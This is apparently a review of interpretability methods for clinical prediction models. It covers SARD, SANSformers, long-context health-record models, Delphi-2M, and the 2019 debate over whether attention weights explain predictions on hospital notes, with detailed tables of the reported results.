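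The test set had only about 350 deaths, so the standard error of each AUROC for death is about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise, but differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points are still too small to rank the designs. Kodialam and colleagues conclude that reverse distillation is a main reason for the gains. They don't know why mixing visits helps with surgery but hardly helps with the other outcomes.

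Restricting SARD to the codes that the linear model had kept brought no gain over the baseline, so filtering out irrelevant codes cannot replace the imitation stage of reverse distillation. The linear model also selects a period for each code, and a filter loses that information. In experiments with artificial data, reverse distillation helped most when only a small share of the features was relevant, as in patient records.

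### Which visits did the model use?

Kodialam and colleagues examined single predictions by tracing each detector's result back to the one visit it came from. They scored that visit by multiplying the result by the detector's weight in the last layer, and added the scores together when several detectors' results came from the same visit. Like RETAIN's contributions, the visits' scores add up to the log-odds of the predicted outcome.

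One example is a woman aged 90 or over who died in the period studied. SARD gave her a score of 71.1%, and the linear model gave her 5.4%. She had more than 700 visits, and the table shows the four with the highest scores.

| Year | Main content of the visit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Surgery on a chronic leg ulcer; irregular heartbeat; an old heart attack | 0.487 |
| 2015 | Clinic visit with a flu vaccination; high blood pressure; irregular heartbeat; anaemia | 0.467 |
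| 2016 | Widening of a blocked leg artery | 0.345 |
| 2011 | Hospital visit with an acute heart attack | 0.337 |

A score of 71.1% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.90, but these four visits add up to 1.64. Other visits, or a constant that the paper doesn't list, must have lowered the total by about 0.74. A list of only the highest scores leaves out whatever lowered the patient's predicted risk.

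The scores are also computed after self-attention has mixed information between visits, so a high score for the ulcer surgery may come from other visits. Kodialam and colleagues therefore examined that visit's attention weights. In the first set of weights in the first layer, the largest were on visits from 2011, when the woman had a heart attack and a heart valve operation. Kodialam and colleagues suggest that SARD used this history to rate the later visit as more dangerous, which the linear model could not do.

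The sizes of the weights make this story less convincing. The three largest were 0.036, 0.013 and 0.009. With 512 visits, an equal share is about 0.002, so the visit with the largest weight got about 18 times its share, but the three together got less than 6% of the total. The paper interprets only one of four sets of weights in detail. SARD also could not date the heart attack to 2011, because it gives everything more than a year old the same time code. Deleting the 2011 visits and running the model again would be a direct test, but the paper does not report doing this. Kodialam and colleagues say such methods need further work before anyone uses them to justify clinical decisions.

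Across all test patients, one unit in SARD's model for death had a correlation of 0.40 with the linear model's feature for hearing loss at any time in the past and 0.32 with its feature for dementia. Without reverse distillation, none of the 10,000 strongest correlations between units and features involved hearing loss. This is good evidence that SARD kept some of what it learned by imitating the linear model, but a correlation does not show how much a unit affects the prediction.

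### SANSformers: the same task without attention

Self-attention adds so little for two of SARD's three outcomes that a simpler mechanism might work as well. In *SANSformers* (first released in 2021, published in 2024), Kumar, Ilin and colleagues argue that self-attention "might be too complex for this application". They point out that consecutive visits, unlike neighbouring words, can concern unrelated health problems.

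Their model keeps most of the transformer but replaces self-attention with a "mixer", which combines visits using a learned table with one number for every pair of positions. The number for the third and seventh visits is the same for every patient, whereas self-attention computes it from the content of the visits. The model then multiplies the result, coordinate by coordinate, by another vector from the same visit, which lets the patient's data influence the output. In the "additive" version, a visit is the sum of its codes. The "axial" version also mixes the codes within a visit.

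Kumar and colleagues used a Finnish register of about 1.05 million people aged 65 or over, with an average of 58 visits each. The main task was to predict how many visits a patient would make in the next year. They also predicted in-hospital death using MIMIC-IV. The table gives rank correlations for visits, where 1 means the model puts patients in exactly the right order, and AUROCs for death.

| Model | Visits, type 2 diabetes | Death in hospital | Visits, bipolar disorder |
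|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.446 |
| RETAIN | 0.509 | 0.707 | 0.398 |
| SARD | 0.516 | 0.742 | 0.442 |
| SANSformer, additive | 0.521 | 0.759 | 0.548 |
| SANSformer, axial | 0.518 | 0.761 | 0.522 |

In the first two columns, every model started from random values, so SARD ran without reverse distillation. In the last column, which covers only 827 patients, all the neural networks were first trained to predict how many visits people in the wider population would have. SARD's correlation rose from 0.136 to 0.442 with this pretraining and to 0.439 with reverse distillation. Even with the same pretraining, SARD did clearly worse than the attention-free models.

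This comparison has weaknesses as a test of self-attention. To predict numbers of visits, Kumar and colleagues averaged SARD's hidden states instead of using its detectors, which had been important for predicting death in the original study. MIMIC-IV has only about two visits per patient, so there are few visits for self-attention to relate to one another. Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of their own model one at a time, but they never added self-attention to it, which would have isolated the effect of self-attention.

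Kumar and colleagues' results show that a model can predict well from coded records without self-attention, and that performance depends heavily on the amount of data. For 123 patients with multiple sclerosis, the linear model had the best rank correlation for visits, at 0.533, compared with 0.510 for the pretrained axial SANSformer and 0.082 for SARD with reverse distillation, though the test set had only 27 patients. Kumar and colleagues say they would choose the linear model for this group, partly because it is interpretable.

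### Do longer histories help?

SARD and SANSformers don't show whether including old events helps. Wornow and colleagues tested this by training the same designs with lower and higher limits on the number of entries. Llama and GPT are transformers. Mamba keeps a running memory, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record. Hyena uses long learned filters. The table gives average AUROCs at the lowest and highest limits.

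| Design | Limit on entries | Long stay, readmission or intensive care | New diagnoses | Abnormal laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 → 16,000 | 0.820 → 0.831 | 0.725 → 0.756 | 0.835 → 0.855 |
| Llama | 512 → 4,000 | 0.822 → 0.826 | 0.739 → 0.741 | 0.829 → 0.847 |
| GPT | 512 → 4,000 | 0.830 → 0.828 | 0.730 → 0.734 | 0.845 → 0.845 |
| Hyena | 1,000 → 16,000 | 0.813 → 0.755 | 0.740 → 0.664 | 0.849 → 0.799 |

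Longer histories helped Mamba on all three groups of tasks and Llama mainly on laboratory results. They made almost no difference to GPT and made Hyena worse. Mamba, the best model for long records, has no self-attention, but no transformer in the study could use more than about 4,000 entries. Running one on 16,000 entries would have taken roughly 16 times as much computation.

Mamba's average AUROC lead of 0.03 over the previous best model also depends heavily on coeliac disease. Its lead on that task was 0.194, which accounts for about two-fifths of the average gain over 14 tasks, but the test set had only 21 positive cases. For readmission within 30 days, the lead was 0.005, which could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was 0.070, for predicting low blood sodium.

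Many patients have short histories. Half of the patients in the training data had 121 events or fewer, and a minority with very long records raises the average to 1,364. Longer limits can only matter for patients whose records fill the current limit, who are often the sickest.

Wornow and colleagues expected longer histories to help partly because repeated entries, such as copied diagnoses, push other events out of a short window. They divided patients into four groups by how many of their distinct entries appeared more than once. For Mamba with 1,000 entries, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.064 in the least repetitive group and 0.079 in the most repetitive. With 16,000 entries, the scores were 0.061 and 0.075. The longer history improved both groups' scores by about 6%, so the gap between them hardly changed. When patients were grouped by how irregularly their entries were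 spaced in time, longer histories again improved the score in every group, but the gap between the most and least irregular groups widened slightly. Some of the difference between groups may arise because sicker patients have more outcomes to predict, which can raise the Brier score by itself.

Adding special entries to mark the time between visits made the predictions slightly worse. Kumar and colleagues found that removing the time gaps from their axial model changed its results by only 0.001. These models gained little from explicit information about time gaps, even though the gaps matter in medicine.

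### Generative models and Delphi-2M

Wornow and colleagues' generative models learn to predict the next entry in a record. For most of the tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors. They also used the models directly, generating 20 possible futures per patient and counting how many contained the outcome. With this second method, a longer history often made predictions worse. Mamba's AUROC for readmission was 0.720 with 1,000 entries and 0.643 with 16,000, while the older model with a trained classifier reached 0.810.

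Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, avoided much of the repetition by giving their model, Delphi-2M, each diagnosis only once, at the age when it first appeared. The model covers more than 1,000 diseases, along with sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use. The software inserts "no event" entries at random, on average one every five years, so that healthy periods don't leave long gaps. Delphi-2M is a modified GPT-2 with only 2.2 million parameters, and it predicts both the next event and the time until it happens.

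The researchers trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 1.93 million people in Denmark without changing it. In the British validation data, its AUROC for the next diagnosis averaged about 0.76 across diseases, after accounting for age and sex. It fell to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

In another test, Delphi-2M received each person's record up to the age of 60 and generated one possible future. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. Past diagnoses therefore improve the forecasts, but most of the advantage fades with time.

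Shmatko and colleagues applied explanation methods to the trained Delphi-2M model. These revealed clusters of diseases that tend to occur together, and how a disease's effects on later health change over time. They also exposed biases the model had learned from its training data. Finding these biases is a useful sign that the explanations are faithful, because a faithful explanation has to include the artefacts a model relies on as well as the medical patterns.

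*Status-Aware Self-Supervised Forecasting for Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) continues the work on pretraining with full histories. It trains a model to forecast a patient's future state from the whole past, treating the record as sets of events instead of fitting it to a regular time grid. But a longer record can't make up for a missing measurement. Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test of long-term blood sugar that doctors already use to diagnose the disease.

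## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation, tested on hospital discharge summaries

None of the studies that drew heat maps for Patient2Vec, BiteNet and SARD reported deleting the highlighted entries to see whether the prediction changed. Language researchers began testing such maps in 2019, and two of the datasets they used came from a hospital. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained the same kind of model on the same data and disputed what the earlier experiments had proved.

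### Two questions about a discharge summary

A discharge summary is the account that hospital staff write when a patient leaves. Both tasks use summaries from MIMIC-III. The model reads the words of the summary instead of a list of codes, so each attention weight belongs to a word.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the summary have the ICD code for diabetes? | Is the patient's anaemia chronic or acute? |
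| Average length | 1,858 words | 2,188 words |
| Training summaries | 1,353 with the code, 6,381 without | 3,251 chronic, 1,847 acute |
| Test summaries | 319 with the code, 1,295 without | 802 chronic, 460 acute |
| F1 score in the original study | 0.79 | 0.92 |

In both tasks, the model identifies a diagnosis from the hospital stay that the text describes, not a future one. A few words may be enough to determine the diagnosis, so attention weights should explain predictions here if they do anywhere.

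Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM with a single hop of attention, which scores each hidden state with the same tanh formula as the 2017 sentence model. For comparison, they trained a second model whose encoder handles every word separately, so no information passes between positions before the attention layer.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and the change in the model's output after deleting a single word.

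They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A τ of 0.40 means the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the averages.

| Summaries | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
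|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| With diabetes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Chronic anaemia | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

In another version of the paper, Jain and Wallace give gradient figures of 0.38 to 0.47 for diabetes and 0.42 to 0.43 for anaemia. All the gradient figures show moderate agreement at best, but they are among the higher correlations in the study. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, τ was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. A follow-up, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), again found only a modest correlation for an LSTM.

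Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients omit a word's influence on the weights, as RETAIN's contributions do. Deleting a word and rerunning the model includes this influence, and the correlations were about the same.

The weights agreed far better with the gradients when there was no mixing between positions (last column of the table), which suggests that mixing causes the poor agreement. Jain and Wallace suggest that the problem comes from computing weights from hidden states, which any word in the text may have influenced, and then displaying those weights over the original words. In further support, Mohankumar and colleagues trained an LSTM to keep its hidden states different from one another, and the correlation between its attention weights and the gradients rose by a relative 65% on average.

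### Is agreement a good test?

Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, although a reader of a heat map looks only at the few brightest words. If attention and the gradient agreed perfectly on the top 20 words of a 1,858-word summary, and their rankings of the rest were unrelated, τ would be only about 0.02, because 98% of the pairs contain none of those 20 words. A τ of 0.40 therefore comes almost entirely from words that nobody would highlight, and we can't use it to judge whether the highlighted words are right.

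Mohankumar and colleagues criticised the measure for this reason, and Jain and Wallace accept that irrelevant words may add noise. They reply that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion, yet those two agree better than attention agrees with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Noise should also have affected the model that processes each word separately. This is a good answer to the claim that noise alone explains their result, but they concede that attention might still agree with gradients and deletion on the top few words.

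Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, object to judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They compared attention with five attribution methods, using an LSTM like the one in the 2019 study and DistilBERT, a small transformer. On DistilBERT, the attribution methods hardly agreed with one another. Two of them, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate the same quantity, but the τ between them on film reviews was only 0.11. If methods designed to measure importance disagree this much, attention's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention. Neely and colleagues also question whether there is a single ideal ranking for attention to match.

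This objection is weaker against the original experiment. On film reviews with the LSTM, the attribution methods agreed with one another at 0.56 to 0.94, while attention agreed with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. Some of those methods build on each other, which inflates their agreement, but LIME works differently and still agreed with the others at 0.56 or more. Jain and Wallace studied this kind of model, but nobody in this exchange ran the five methods on discharge summaries.

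Neely and colleagues instead recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition. That would test plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses a different measure, mutual information, which is how much a hidden state reveals about the output. For a bidirectional LSTM with this form of attention, the agreement between mutual information and the attention weights averaged 0.92. This result is much more favorable to attention, but it concerns hidden states and is averaged over a whole test set, while a doctor looking at one summary wants to know about the words in it.

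### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace also randomly shuffled each text's attention weights across positions, keeping its hidden states fixed, and recorded how much the output changed. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change. In many texts with a large weight on one word, shuffling hardly changed the prediction.

This can happen because the last layer in effect gives each hidden state its own score, and the log-odds of the outcome are the attention-weighted average of these scores. In a text with five positions, for example, one position might have a weight of 0.834 and the other four 0.0415 each.

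| Scores of the five hidden states | Probability with the original weights | Probability when the large weight moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at the position with the large weight; −3 at the other four | 99% | 7% |
| −4 at all five | 2% | 2% |

Shuffling the attention weights changes the prediction for the first text because its hidden states lead to different predictions. In the second text, all the hidden states lead to the same prediction, so changing the weights can't alter it.

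In the diabetes task, shuffling the attention weights greatly changed the prediction for summaries that the model classified as positive. Jain and Wallace call this an exception and suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability falls when those words lose their weight. For negative summaries, large changes to the weights had little effect.

One would expect that difference from a sensible model. The model predicts negative because the summary contains no sign of diabetes, and no word in the text can represent that absence. The weights must still sum to 1, so the heat map highlights some words anyway. Four out of five summaries in the diabetes test set are negative, and a heat map over one of them would suggest a reason that doesn't exist.

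Hidden states can also agree because the encoder has copied the evidence to many positions, as in Tutek and Šnajder's experiments with single positions. The text then contains decisive words, but the weights don't identify them. The shuffling test alone can't distinguish this case from a lack of evidence.

### Searching for different weights with the same output

Random shuffles might miss a set of weights that tells a very different story, so Jain and Wallace also searched for one. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

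JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a, m) + ½ KL(b, m), where m = (a + b)/2

It ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different positions. For example, two sets of weights over five events are 0.44 apart if each puts 0.834 on a different event.

For many texts, the search found alternative attention weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights were largest on the word "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review with either set. The diabetes summaries split as before, with only similar weights found for positive summaries but very different ones for negative summaries.

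Jain and Wallace conclude that nobody can claim the model reached its prediction because it gave large weights to particular words, since other weights would have led to the same prediction. But they acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce those other weights, and that a prediction might have several valid explanations.

### The two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and did not contest them. Their objections concern the altered weights.

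Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an experimenter can't simply swap attention weights, because the model computes them with a layer that it learned together with the encoder and the classifier. The search for alternative weights bypassed that layer and solved a separate problem for each text, so it never produced a model that would assign those weights. The search was also loosely constrained. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that for a film review of average length, it could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. A diabetes summary has about ten times as many weights.

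A definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports part of this objection. It requires tests of faithfulness to use only changes that the model's training has covered. Training doesn't cover shuffled attention weights, so this rule would exclude tests that shuffle them. It would also exclude much of the evidence from deletion tests, because training usually doesn't cover deleted words.

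The objection is a sound reason not to treat the alternative weights as an equally good explanation, but it is less persuasive against the shuffling test. If the output stays the same however the weights are shuffled, their position didn't determine it, regardless of how the model computed them.

The other objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's words, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Suppose a summary mentions diabetes in the medical history, the medication list and the discharge plan. A heat map that highlights only the medication list shows a real reason, even though highlighting the history would have been just as good.

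Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply and answered that the model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The difference matters if the medication list is wrong, because a doctor who sees only that highlight might expect correcting it to change the prediction, but the other two mentions would keep the prediction the same. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to defend showing attention weights over the sentences of legal cases.

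### Does the model need attention, and how stable are the weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed first checking whether attention contributes anything. They trained the same LSTM with equal weights on every position and compared its F1 scores with those of the model with learned attention.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
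| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

For the last two tasks, attention added almost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later tests because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. One of the dropped tasks, which used baseball and hockey posts, had produced the weakest correlations among the original study's text classification tasks.

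The two hospital tasks gained most from attention, so they are the best test cases in the group. Even on these tasks, the LSTM with equal attention weights kept most of its accuracy. Its encoder can evidently capture much of the relevant information without learned attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much the attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values, and compared each model's attention weights with those of the original. For diabetes-negative summaries, the weights varied widely. In their view, this makes the very different weights found in the earlier search less impressive, because ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot.

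This finding also counts against showing the weights to doctors. A hospital that retrained its model with new starting values could get a different heat map for the same negative summary. Each map might correctly describe the model that produced it, but wouldn't show anything stable about the patient.

### Training a whole model to use different weights

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. Such a model must produce weights with its own attention layer, using the same parameters for every summary. For each summary, training minimises

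(difference between the two models' outputs) − λ × KL(adversary's weights, original weights)

A larger λ rewards the adversary more for moving its weights away from the original ones. The table shows the average distance between the two sets of weights, again on the scale from 0 to 0.69, and the F1 score on the test summaries.

| λ | Diabetes, distance | Diabetes, F1 | Anaemia, distance | Anaemia, F1 |
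|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.779 | 0.056 | 0.936 |
| 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.194 | 0.938 |
| 0.0005 | 0.494 | 0.759 | 0.481 | 0.942 |
| 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.576 | 0.938 |
| 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0.692 | 0.875 |

With λ at 0.0002, the diabetes adversary was as accurate as the original model, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average. Its weights were four times as far from the original's as those of a model trained only to imitate the outputs. For anaemia, the weights could move even further without making the predictions worse. As Wiegreffe and Pinter say, this confirms the original paper's central claim under stricter conditions.

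However, when the diabetes weights moved to a distance of 0.646, the F1 score fell to 0.690, slightly below the LSTM's score with equal weights. Positive diabetes summaries were the ones where weights were hardest to change without affecting predictions, as in the shuffling test. On most datasets, searching for alternative weights one text at a time had allowed much larger changes than a complete model could achieve, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call the search's result a considerable exaggeration.

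An adversary is a different model with its own hidden states. Its existence shows that good predictions don't require one particular heat map. A doctor using the original model would want to know whether that model's heat map describes it correctly, and the adversary's existence doesn't show that the heat map is wrong.

### Handing the weights to a simpler model

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network had to use the LSTM's weights for each summary in training and testing. If the weights identify important words, they should help a network that can't use context. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row shows the score, calculated from the test set, for always answering "diabetes" or "chronic".

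| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |
| No network, same answer every time | 0.33 | 0.78 |

For diabetes, the simpler network scored nearly twice as high with the LSTM's weights as with equal weights, and higher than with the weights it learned itself. This is strong evidence that the LSTM's weights contain useful information about the words, because a network without context couldn't have benefited so much from arbitrary numbers.

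Wiegreffe and Pinter also read the adversary's low diabetes score as a sign that its weights had lost something the original had learned. But they used the adversary with λ at 0.001, whose own F1 score had dropped to 0.690, so its weights might have helped less because it was a worse model. The milder adversary with λ at 0.0002 matched the original's accuracy and would have been a fairer choice. On the two film review datasets, adversaries that kept their accuracy still supplied poor weights, so the general point doesn't depend only on the diabetes result.

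For anaemia, the adversary's weights helped just as much as the original ones, with a score of 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this outlier to the fact that most of the summaries are positive and that positive summaries tend to contain a few telling words. This made the original weights hard to replace, so the adversary's weights stayed closer to them, at a distance of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That gap is small on a scale that ends at 0.69. A simpler reading is that a long summary contains several different sets of words from which a network can recognise chronic anaemia. Two quite different heat maps would then be equally useful, which is the situation that worried Jain and Wallace.

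Attention weights can also be unfaithful even when they help another network predict. The LSTM reads the whole summary before it computes the weights, so the pattern of weights could itself encode the answer. For example, the LSTM could put the largest weight on a drug name when it detects diabetes and on a date when it doesn't. The simpler network could learn this pattern and predict well, even if neither the drug name nor the date had influenced the LSTM's decision.

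### Removing the highest-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier test to attention. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the last layer, not whether each hidden state represents the word at its position. Their data were questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews of films, businesses and products, and included no hospital texts.

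They set the largest weight to zero, scaled up the others so they again summed to 1, and reran the last layer. Without the rescaling, the summary vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. They then did the same with a randomly chosen item.

Removing the top item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. On Yahoo Answers, removing the top item reversed the decision in 8.7% of texts where removing the random item did not, and the opposite happened in 1.3%. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal reversed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Repetition may partly explain the result, since several sentences in one text can reveal the same topic.

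To account for repeated information, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight, largest first, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared this ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention ranking did. Models that used attention over single words often kept their decision until most of the words had been removed, so the few words with high weights could not have been the whole reason for it.

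Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder let each hidden state draw only on the two words to either side, and sooner still when the model had no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better. These results match the contrast between the LSTM and the separate words on discharge summaries, although the data and the test were different.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, but they limit this claim to text classification. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes similar findings for transformers. When researchers removed sets of weights, the sets with the highest averages were not necessarily the most important. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes later work showing that developers can deliberately produce misleading attention weights.

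### Which definition of explanation each side needs

Jain and Wallace want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it identifies the inputs responsible for the output. They also require that very different weights not lead to the same prediction. Under that definition, their case holds for LSTMs on most of the texts they tested. The weights agree only moderately with other measures, and for many texts the prediction doesn't depend on the weights. The two rival papers support this case more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the adversaries they trained should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

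Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention works under weaker definitions of explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, the existence of other plausible accounts doesn't disqualify it. If it only has to give a partial view inside the model, attention weights qualify, because they show how the model combined its hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that learned weights can contain real information about words, and that a fair test needs a task on which attention matters and a measure of ordinary variation. They say that judging plausibility requires human evaluation, but neither paper asked any doctors, so neither shows that doctors find heat maps over discharge summaries plausible.

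Later work has taken up the question in newer models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the use of attention as explanation as contested. It tests language models by redistributing 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

Software that tells a doctor "the model flagged this patient because of these words" makes a claim about faithfulness, so the weaker definitions can't justify it. The diabetes results give such a claim some support for positive predictions, because moving the attention weights changes the output in those cases. But this only shows that the output depended on the hidden states at those positions, not that it depended on the highlighted words.

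## Predicting readmission, death and complications from clinical notes

Hospitals often want forecasts, such as whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. No word in the notes states the answer, unlike in the diabetes and anaemia tasks. Developers have offered attention weights as explanations of these forecasts too. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) introduced a transformer that predicts readmission from notes. It illustrates the idea by plotting one of the model's 144 sets of attention weights for a single sentence about heart failure. Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019) presented attention as a way to interpret predictions of readmission and death after intensive care.

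*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, by Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), examines both whether attention improves the models' predictions and whether the attention weights in those same models explain them.

### Five tasks at two hospitals

| Task | Notes the model receives | Average length in words | Positive cases in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care | All up to that point | 3,865 | 735 of 5,000 |
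| Death within a year | All up to discharge, without the discharge summary | 3,901 | 677 of 5,000 |
| Which of 25 conditions the patient has | All up to the end of intensive care | 3,641 | Varies by condition |
| Readmission for complications of hip surgery | Notes from the surgical patients' records | 2,624 | 75 of 794 |
| Readmission for complications of knee surgery | The same | 2,586 | 48 of 630 |

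The first three tasks use MIMIC-III. The other two use the records of 7,174 patients who had a hip or knee replaced at Massachusetts General Hospital. The main model is a bidirectional LSTM with one hop of attention, as in the study of discharge summaries. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace compared it with an LSTM without attention and with logistic regression on word counts, which ignores word order.

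### Attention brings the LSTM level with word counts

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUROC by 8 to 13 points, far more than chance would explain on the large test sets. But this only brought the LSTM to within a point of logistic regression, a much simpler model. For hip complications, logistic regression had a higher AUPRC (0.32 against 0.24), though the difference is uncertain because there were only 75 positive cases.

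Later studies disagree about how well word counts compare with deep networks. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* reports that deep networks beat them by several points at predicting death and readmission. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes*, found the opposite with 2,000 notes written after spine surgery. Logistic regression on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for two small fine-tuned transformers. However, one of the transformers was trained on only a tenth of the data.

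Attention may have improved the predictions by making the LSTM easier to train, rather than by learning which words matter. An LSTM without pooling normally passes on only its final hidden states, which here come at the end of up to 3,900 words. During training, the error signal fades as it travels back through all those steps. *Why and when should you pool?* (2020) shows that several kinds of pooling, including attention, ease this problem by connecting every position directly to the output.

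*Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions* (Mohammadi, Vahdat and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with max pooling, which has no learned weights, on the same 7,174 surgical patients, using coded data as well as notes. With records from the three months before surgery and the day of surgery, the plain LSTM had an AUROC of 0.736 for hips and 0.722 for knees. Attention raised this to 0.822 and 0.885, while max pooling raised it to 0.871 and 0.918. Max pooling was ahead in 11 of 14 combinations of surgery and time window. Much of the gain in 2019 therefore probably came from pooling itself rather than from learned weights.

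The same study does contain some evidence that learned weights suppress irrelevant input. One of its encoders processes each word separately, so the error signal doesn't fade over a long chain of steps. On notes alone, learned weights and plain averaging did equally well on average. The coded data alone gave an AUROC of about 0.73 at best. Across the 14 combinations, adding them to the notes lowered the AUROC by an average of 9 points with plain averaging but only 2 points with learned weights.

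Attention fell far short of suppressing all irrelevant records. The knee model with an LSTM and attention scored 0.920 with six months of history but 0.848 with three years. Adding older records would not have lowered the score if attention had removed everything irrelevant.

### Why the encoder changes the agreement with gradients

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace tested the attention weights as explanations by comparing them with gradients, again using Kendall's τ. The table gives the average τ for patients without and with the outcome.

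| Task | LSTM encoder | Encoder that treats words separately |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Hip complications | 0.24 and 0.33 | 0.59 and 0.55 |
| Knee complications | 0.38 and 0.49 | 0.65 and 0.60 |
| 25 conditions (overall) | 0.24 | 0.89 |

All of these correlations were statistically significant in every note, but with thousands of words even a weak correlation is significant. A τ of 0.24 means that attention and the gradient rank only 62% of word pairs in the same order.

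The formula for the prediction explains most of the difference between the columns. The last layer computes a score from the weighted sum of hidden states. Jain and Wallace had computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed. Under that rule, when each hidden state depends only on its own word,

effect of word t = aₜ × (effect of word t on the score through hₜ)

The attention weight aₜ is one of two factors in the gradient, so some agreement is built in. It isn't perfect, because a word can have a large weight and a vector that hardly affects the score. In an LSTM, word t can change every hidden state, and its effect is a sum over all positions:

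effect of word t = a₁ × (effect through h₁) + a₂ × (effect through h₂) + … + aₙ × (effect through hₙ)

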